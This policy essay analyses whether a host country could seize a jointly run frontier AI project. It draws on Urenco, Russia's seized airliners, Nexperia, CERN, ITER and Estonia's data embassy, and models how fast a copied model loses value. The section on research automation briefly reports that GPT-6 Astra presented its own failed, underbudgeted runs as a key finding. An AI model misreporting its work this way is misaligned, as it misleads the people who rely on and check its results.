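Urenco, the uranium enrichment company, has divided its plants among several countries for half a century. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the partnership by treaty in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. It has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and, since 2010, Eunice in New Mexico. Each of the four has less than a third of the company's capacity, whereas Forethought's plan would put half of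 the computing power in the United States.

The owners also control who can obtain the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. A separate company, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), designs and builds them. Urenco owned all of ETC until 2006, when the French company that is now Orano bought half. ETC supplies the French and American plants on "black box" terms, meaning the operator runs the machines but has no access to their design. A committee of the three founding governments must agree unanimously before the technology goes to another country.

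If Britain, the Netherlands or Germany seized the plant on its soil, it would get centrifuges that can run for decades, but it could not easily obtain more of the same design. The other plants could continue to supply customers, and the other two governments could retaliate against the plants on their own soil, which the seizing state had helped pay for. None of the three has seized a plant, but their close alliance may explain this just as well as the company's design does, since none has had much reason to try.

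The arrangement protected the machines better than the knowledge of how to build them. In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to develop its own enrichment programme and later tested nuclear weapons, but it needed years of engineering and a large network of foreign suppliers to turn the designs into a working plant. By contrast, a government that copied a finished model's weights could run them within days if it had enough chips.

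## Dependence on chips, researchers and new models after a seizure

A host that copied a frontier model but could not train a better one would still be running the same model years later. Training takes new chips and skilled researchers, and the host's former partners may supply some of both. How much the host gains from a break therefore depends on how quickly the copy goes out of date and whether the host can train a replacement without those partners.

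### How fast a copied model loses value

As an illustration, suppose that using the copy is worth 1 to the host in the first year, and that the copy then loses a share g of its remaining value each year. If g is one half, the copy is worth 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. With the discount factor δ, the whole series is worth this much today:

K = 1/(1 − δ(1 − g))

| Value lost each year (g) | Total value of the copy (K) at δ = 0.9 |
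|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 |
| 25% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.3 |

In the earlier example, the project's average yearly surplus was 1, and the deal failed if K was above 7, even when the partners gave the host the whole surplus. K would exceed 7 if the copy never lost value, but would be far below 7 if the copy lost half its value each year.

The partners would still have to give the host a larger share to offset the risk. With 52 percent of the surplus going to the host, the limit was only about 1.7, so a copy worth 1.8 would narrowly break the deal unless the host's share rose to about 53 percent. Decay also does little to protect the deal if the model is extremely valuable at the start. A copy worth 4 in its first year would have a K of about 7.3, over the higher limit, even if it lost half its value every year.

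Nobody publishes a figure for g, but several measures track how fast new models pull ahead of old ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length has been doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, after a year a host stuck with a model that could do one-hour tasks would face rivals whose models could do ten-hour ones.

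Another measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in November (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) uses them to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

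The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of delayed research then arrived at once. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. Judged by loss alone, a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have looked nearly current at the end of 2025, when it was badly out of date.

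The pace of AI progress also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, except on an index built from WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

A model's value to a government depends on its use as well as its capability. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters loses little when a better one comes out, but a military cyber unit could lose most of its advantage once the other side's defences run on a newer model. Losing half the value each year seems a fair guess for competitive uses, but too high for routine office work.

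### Chips already installed and chips still to come

The chips in a seized data centre would keep working for years. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. Meta counted 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent would fail in a year at that rate, and 62 percent would still be working after five years without replacements. Many faults do not destroy the chip, so actual losses would probably be smaller.

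The host would also have no trouble finding other work for the chips. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, the chips allocated to Astra-class work in one set of training workloads fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved enough work on other models onto those chips to make up about 85 percent of the drop.

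The greater danger for the host is falling behind. Suppose the host and its former partners start with equal computing power, the partners double theirs every year, and the host can't buy any more. The host's share of the combined total drops from a half to a third after one year, a fifth after two and a ninth after three.

Whether anyone could impose such a stop depends on a supply chain in which a few countries each control one stage. The times below are rough estimates.

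| Country | What its companies supply | When a stop would begin to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips (TSMC) | Within months |
| South Korea | Much of the fast memory built into AI chips | Within months |
| Japan | Specialized chemicals and factory equipment | Months for chemicals, longer for equipment |
| Netherlands | The machines that print the finest circuits (ASML, the only maker) | Years, unless servicing stops too |
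| Germany | Mirrors for ASML's machines (Zeiss) | Years |

ASML's monopoly is the best known of these, but cutting off its machines would take effect slowly, because a chip factory can keep using the ones it has. Memory chips would run out much sooner. Forethought's plan includes four of the five countries as founders but leaves out Taiwan, which could do the most damage.

If the host were the United States, it could retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States would invite an American ban on exporting light sources, and both countries' chip industries would suffer. Nvidia and AMD, which design most AI chips, are American, and the United States also claims the right to control foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it could try to cut off the partners' own data centres.

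China is the main test of what cutting off supplies can do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Dutch government has withheld ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines since 2019. Four years into the American controls, Moonshot AI's Kimi models were still close to the best American ones on some tests. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, rented them abroad, smuggled some and made their own. The United States also moved to loosen its controls in December 2025, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. Partner governments would have to keep up their embargo despite similar commercial pressure at home, and most of them depend on the United States for their defence.

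### Could the researchers leave?

When the Soviet Union recalled its nuclear experts from China in 1960, they left because they worked for the Soviet state. Most AI researchers work for companies and can ignore their own government's request to return.

Few of the foreign researchers in the United States come from countries that would be partners. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The remaining quarter covers every other country, including all eight of the smaller founders in Forethought's plan.

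Foreign AI researchers also tend to stay in the country where they work. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, despite worsening relations between the two countries and tighter visa rules. A seizure might offend researchers more than a trade war did, but if they left they would have to give up high salaries and access to the largest computers.

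A smaller host than the United States would be more exposed to losing researchers after a seizure. If most of the project's researchers had moved there for the project, they would have fewer ties to the country, and other laboratories would be eager to hire them. Eaton and Gersovitz's model, in which the foreign managers go home after a seizure, fits such a host better than it fits the United States.

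### When the model can do the research

The main argument against relying on researchers is that AI may soon do much of their work. A host that seized a model capable of AI research would have a substitute for foreign staff.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report from November, covers how its own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

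In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is roughly right, a host that kept the best model could lose many foreign researchers and still be better off.

The agents' abilities are uneven, though. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. They are also weak at judging what matters. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

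Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's ordinary work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch's staff caught the mistake, but a host that had lost its experienced researchers might have spent months of computing time following up the mistaken finding.

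All this concerns a few months of 2026, and the direction is plain. METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Extending the earlier illustration gives a sense of what is at stake. Suppose a frozen copy loses half its value each year, but the host can improve it alone at some fraction of the pace of the best laboratories elsewhere. Ignoring what that research costs:

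| Host's pace compared with the frontier | Value lost each year | Total value of the copy (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 13% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0 |

K passes 7 at about 93 percent of the frontier's pace, and beyond that point no division of the surplus would keep the host from breaking the deal. An AI able to replace most foreign staff could therefore remove the check that decay provides, and the partners might not foresee this until the model existed.

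If the partners had kept a copy of the model, they would have AI researchers too. Both sides could then run as many as their chips allowed, and the side with more computing power would have the advantage. In its September post, OpenAI says that computing power may likewise become a more important limit inside the company as other limits ease. As AI becomes able to do more of the research, the partners therefore gain less by withdrawing people and more by withholding chips.

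### Leased aircraft in Russia

Russia's seizure of foreign airliners shows how long a state can use complex equipment after the makers stop supporting it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying several hundred Boeing and Airbus jets leased from foreign companies. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance, and gave the owners until March 28 to end their leases. On March 14 President Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the jets in Russia and keep them. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, lost more than a hundred jets.

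By that August, Reuters had reported that Russian airlines were stripping some jets for parts. A year later it found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts had reached the airlines anyway, much of it through middlemen in countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and nearly 112 million in 2024. They mostly kept the seized jets away from countries where the owners could repossess them.

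The owners got money, largely from insurers, but this did not ground the fleet. A Russian insurer paid AerCap 645 million dollars in 2023 for aircraft and engines leased to Aeroflot, and in June 2025 the High Court in London awarded AerCap about a billion dollars more under its war-risk policy.

The case suggests that cutting off hardware may not be enough to protect a joint AI project. AI chips, like aircraft parts, are small and valuable, and a determined host could buy some through third countries, although filling a new data centre takes tens of thousands. The case is a much weaker guide to models. An airliner from 2022 does the same job in 2025 almost as well as a new one, so Russia needed only to keep its jets flying. The holder of a 2022 AI model would have needed an entirely different model by 2025.

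### Nexperia and the missing half of a supply chain

In the Netherlands, the foreign owner's side held an essential part of production. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. According to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), the Dutch government intervened in September 2025 under a law on the availability of goods, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's supply. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controlling figure, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director and placed nearly all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration, so Wingtech lost control of Nexperia but kept its shares.

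Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Europe, but a plant in Dongguan, China, packaged and tested most of the finished chips. About 70 percent of its shipments came from that plant, according to the head of its Chinese arm in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In early October 2025, China barred the Chinese arm from exporting finished chips. Carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. In November, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

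China's export stop got the order suspended in under two months, far faster than any arbitration, but Wingtech did not get Nexperia back because the court's ruling stayed in force. Nexperia's European side also stopped sending wafers to China, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Wingtech was less able to absorb its loss than Orano was when it lost its mine in Niger, because Wingtech had built its business around Nexperia.

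The Chinese arm started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed work at Dongguan. Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and three others for 2 billion dollars over what it calls a competing supply chain (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech has sued in China for 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, and for the return of control.

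On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese case and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech will appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia are now sounding out investors about a stake in it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to break up the company, while Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations.

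Withholding an input was most effective in the first weeks, when the other side had no substitute, but it also gave that side a reason to find one. The Chinese arm found substitute wafers in less than a year, though it needed them only for simple transistors. Nobody has yet found a substitute for ASML's best machines, so a partner that controlled them could expect its leverage to last much longer.

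### A host that supplies itself

The check is weakest against a host that already makes most of what it needs, as the United States does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares three leading models, which score 166, 164 and 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other. If the joint project's model went out of date, the US government could turn to a newer one from an American company.

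American companies are also getting more out of their chips. Friar (2026) says in *The Work Now Within Reach* that one of OpenAI's models helped cut the company's serving costs by 20 percent. OpenAI plans to start using its own chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026, alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. In tests, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with.

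But even with a new design, American chipmaking still relies on foreign factories, memory and machines. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, and each new factory there will leave the partners with less to withhold. Their leverage over the United States is probably greatest now, before they have signed anything.

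## Placing the project in a small neutral state

The United States would be hard to restrain as a host because of its chips, researchers and competing models. A small neutral state has few of these, so the partners might be safer putting the project's main site there.

### Why a small host might keep its word

A copied model is worth less to a small state than to a large one because a small state has fewer chips to run it on and a smaller economy and army in which to use it. The other members also have little reason to fear that a small state would turn the model against them.

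Such a host might therefore accept a smaller share of the surplus. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the host could seize output worth 4 and needed 0.73 in each good year to keep its word, or 36 percent of the average surplus. Suppose a small host could use only a quarter of that output and had no chips to run a copy. It would need about 0.18 in each good year, or 9 percent of the average surplus.

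But a small host could sell a model it can't use itself. If a larger state would pay it 3 for a copy, the smallest safe payment goes back up to 0.73. Unlike Niger's uranium, model weights could reach a buyer over the internet without the partners knowing.

The argument is also weaker if the project keeps all its chips in the small state, because the host could then seize a working data centre as well as the files.

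Reputation should restrain a country like Switzerland or Luxembourg, which earns much of its income from foreign banks, companies and international organizations. If it seized the property of one, others might leave. But this restraint may be weaker than it looks. If lenders and mine owners care little about how a government treats the other group, a bank in Luxembourg might likewise not move its money over a dispute about AI.

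### What a host agreement promises

Before moving into a country, an international organization usually signs a host agreement, a treaty in which the state gives up some of its powers over the organization's premises, property and staff. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had one with Switzerland since 1955. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), no Swiss official may enter the site without the consent of CERN's director-general. CERN's archives are inviolable, and Switzerland may not search, requisition or expropriate CERN's property. CERN pays no tax on the buildings it owns and uses. Its staff are immune from lawsuits over their official work, and non-Swiss staff pay no Swiss tax on their salaries.

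Either Switzerland or CERN can take a dispute between them to a three-member tribunal. Each chooses one member, and those two choose a president. If they cannot agree on a president, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses one.

However, Switzerland kept some important powers. It may take any precautions its security requires, and must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow. It may also ask to revise the agreement and, if the talks fail, end it on two years' notice. These clauses matter little for CERN, which does no military work. But a frontier AI model would constantly raise security questions, and two years might not be enough to build a replacement site with its own power supply.

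CERN expanded into France, which signed its own agreement with the laboratory in 1965. In a treaty published by the United Nations, France and Switzerland also authorized each other to intervene across the border within the site in listed circumstances. *CERN* (2024), a history by the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, explains that the 7-kilometre accelerator of the 1970s did not fit inside Switzerland. Its protons cross the border on every lap, so neither host could run the machine alone.

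The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar agreement with Kazakhstan, where it keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose commercial supply fails. According to the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the agency owns the uranium and pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan pays for the heating, electricity and local staff. Kazakh inspectors may enter without the agency's consent, but the operator must record each visit and report it to the agency.

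The full agreement, in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), also lets the IAEA install equipment to guard against theft or forcible seizure. If Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the agency has to move the uranium abroad, Kazakhstan pays for the move. A joint AI project could copy that clause, although moving a data centre would cost far more than moving at most 60 cylinders of uranium.

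The inspectors' right of entry could be a weakness, since Kazakhstan has used environmental inspections to pressure the oil companies at Kashagan. But it has little to gain from pressuring the IAEA, because the reserve is small and earns no profit, and Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country. Its good conduct toward the reserve is therefore weak evidence of how a host would treat a valuable AI model.

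### Data embassies

The nearest legal form for protected computing is a data embassy, a set of servers that one state keeps in another under immunities like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg to keep its government running if an attack destroyed its data at home. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets that Estonia backs up there, including its land, business and population registries. Monaco followed in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

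Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention, which protects embassies, also covered servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask said that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

The text of the 2017 agreement is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg officials may not enter the server rooms without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. If the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative.

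| | CERN in Switzerland | IAEA uranium in Kazakhstan | Estonian data in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry without the guest's consent | None listed, but a general security exception | Inspectors, the operator, emergencies | Emergencies |
| Immunity for foreign staff | For official work | For official work, and from arrest | None |
| How the host can leave | Two years' notice, if talks on revision fail | A year's notice before each ten-year term ends, or after a serious breach | Two years' notice |

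Similar wording could cover an AI project's chips as equipment and its model weights as archives. The lack of immunity for people would be a serious gap, because the host could arrest or question engineers who know how to access the system. Luxembourg also has no use for Estonia's land registry, so nobody has tested a data embassy that held something its host badly wanted.

### How CERN and ITER chose their sites

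Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland offered sites for CERN in 1952. According to Nikhef, Copenhagen dropped out partly because it seemed too much the domain of the physicist Niels Bohr, and because the British thought Denmark was too close to Russia. The French site, near Paris, failed mainly because many countries preferred a smaller and less dominant host. That left Arnhem and Geneva, and the Dutch gave way to Geneva because they feared France would withdraw.

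CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to its central location, Switzerland's wartime neutrality and the international organizations already there. Some residents feared that a nuclear laboratory would undermine that neutrality, but the canton approved the laboratory in a June 1953 referendum by 16,539 votes to 7,332.

The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, had a harder time agreeing on a site because two large powers wanted to host it. The European Union proposed Cadarache in southern France, and Japan proposed Rokkasho. China and Russia supported the French site, while South Korea and the United States supported the Japanese one (*Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan*, Physics Today, 2005). The deadlock lasted eighteen months. According to ITER's own history of the decision, the EU at one point suggested going ahead with only China and Russia.

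The two sides settled it by making the host pay more and compensating the loser. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) sets out the terms:

| | Host (European Union) | Losing candidate (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of construction cost | 50%, plus site preparation | 10%, like each other member |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% |
| Components | Buys some from Japan out of its own share | Supplies 20% |
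| Director-general | Backs a Japanese candidate | Proposes the candidate |
| Extra fusion research in Japan | 339 million euros | 339 million euros |

The EU also accepted a voting system that would keep the host from dominating ITER's council. Japan won all this before construction, while it could still hold up the decision. Vernon would expect a partner to be strongest at that point. Japan also got research facilities on its own territory, which the EU could not take back in a later dispute.

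Governments choosing a site for an AI project would probably behave more like ITER's members than CERN's, because the host would gain jobs, electricity infrastructure and perhaps a military advantage. A small state would struggle to compete on ITER's terms, since paying for half of a trillion-dollar project would take about half of Switzerland's annual economic output.

### Crypto AG

Swiss neutrality once served as cover for one of the largest spying operations of the Cold War. Crypto AG, a company in Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Nehring (2020) recounts in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned the company from 1970 and rigged the machines to let them read the messages. Germany sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018.

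In autumn 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting devices with weak encryption, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The service did not warn the customers. It began collecting technical details so that it could break the encryption too, and later worked with the Americans. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* adds that the ministers then in office learned of the affair only in autumn 2019, and that people in the defence ministry had destroyed files.

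A neutral host's spies could similarly help a large state copy a joint project's model, even without their own government's knowledge. The project's members could discover this more easily than Crypto's customers could, because they could put their own engineers inside the data centre. But they would still have to trust chips they did not design, most of which come from American companies.

### How CERN's members excluded Russia

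Scientists from Moscow had worked with CERN since 1967, through most of the Cold War. Russia had observer status, not membership, and took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's member governments suspended that status. CERN (2023) then announced that they would let the agreement expire on November 30, 2024. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable" (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024).

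Before the war, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found posts with European or American institutions and could stay, while others lost their visas. Several hundred belonged to the international institute at Dubna, whose separate agreement with CERN continues. The equipment Russia had contributed also stayed, including detector parts made from more than a million melted-down brass shell casings from the Soviet navy.

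CERN also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of planned equipment, but this loss was too small to change the decision.

Switzerland had not seized anything, and its host agreement was no help to Russia, because it protects CERN from the Swiss government but does not protect participants from one another. A full member would have been safer, because CERN's convention lets the other governments expel a member only if it fails to meet its obligations, and only by a two-thirds majority. A partner in an AI project would similarly be better protected by permanent membership than by a contract that the other partners can let lapse.

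### Pressure from larger states

A host agreement also cannot protect the site from other governments. Kazakhstan must guard the IAEA's uranium and Luxembourg must protect Estonia's servers as well as its own, but neither could keep out the army of a large neighbour. The members could promise to defend the site together, but the member best equipped to do so could probably also seize it most easily.

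A large state is more likely to use economic pressure. In 2009, after American authorities pursued the bank UBS for helping clients evade tax, Switzerland agreed to provide details of about 4,450 accounts despite its tradition of bank secrecy. It also adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Both decisions were defensible, but they show that a small neutral country's main trading partners can still influence what it does.

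In the small-host example, each additional unit of harm that a large state could credibly threaten would add 0.18 units to the payment needed in each good year. The threat could easily outweigh anything the partners were willing to pay.

The United States could also restrict the project's access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given eighteen allies, but not Switzerland, almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a future government could introduce a similar one.

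American influence can continue after the chips arrive. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concluded that a country may not control a data centre on its own soil if a foreign company runs it. They suggest that Washington could use American operators to regulate computing already in place abroad. A neutral site with an American operator would therefore leave the partners exposed to the US government, which they were trying to avoid.

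### Electricity

The largest AI data centres reached about one gigawatt of electrical power in 2026. A data centre of that size running all year would use almost 9 terawatt-hours, more than all of Luxembourg uses. The table compares this with approximate national consumption and includes the 10-gigawatt training run that Epoch AI sketched.

| Country | Electricity used per year (terawatt-hours) | A 1-gigawatt site as a share of this | A 10-gigawatt project as a share of this |
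|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 6.5 | 135% | 1,350% |
| Iceland | 19 | 46% | 460% |
| Switzerland | 57 | 15% | 154% |

Switzerland could perhaps supply a site, but it already imports electricity in most winters. Iceland has abundant hydroelectric and geothermal power, and aluminium smelters use more than half of it, so the project could try to outbid them. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity, which would give its neighbours a way to shut the project down. Of the three, only Switzerland is neutral, since Iceland and Luxembourg belong to NATO.

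None of the three could power a larger project. Forethought expects a trillion-dollar training run. At roughly 50 billion dollars per gigawatt for a data centre full of AI chips, that run would need 20 gigawatts, about three times Switzerland's average consumption. The partners could build power stations for it, but that would take years and add to their sunk costs in the host country.

### Who proposes a neutral site

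The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre there. Some of the strongest support for a Swiss site comes from within Switzerland. Pascal Kaufmann of Lab42, an AI laboratory in Davos, told Swissinfo that the town would be a politically neutral place to develop AI. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher at ETH Zurich, sees the country as a credible host for international AI research and governance.

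The Swiss government has launched an international network for AI computing, ICAIN, and will host the global AI summit in 2027. President Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Both are much smaller undertakings than hosting a frontier project. Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano, has about 10,000 AI chips, a small fraction of what the largest data centres have.

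Other supporters of a "CERN for AI" do not necessarily want it in a neutral country. The European Commission uses the phrase for its own plans, but a spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and the comparison with CERN was symbolic.

A neutral state could more easily host a part of the project that needs little electricity. It could store an encrypted backup of the model under an agreement like Estonia's. It could also hold one share of the decryption key and the deposit from which a tribunal would compensate the partners. If the main host shut the partners out, they could recover the model as it stood at the last backup, but they would need enough chips elsewhere to run it.
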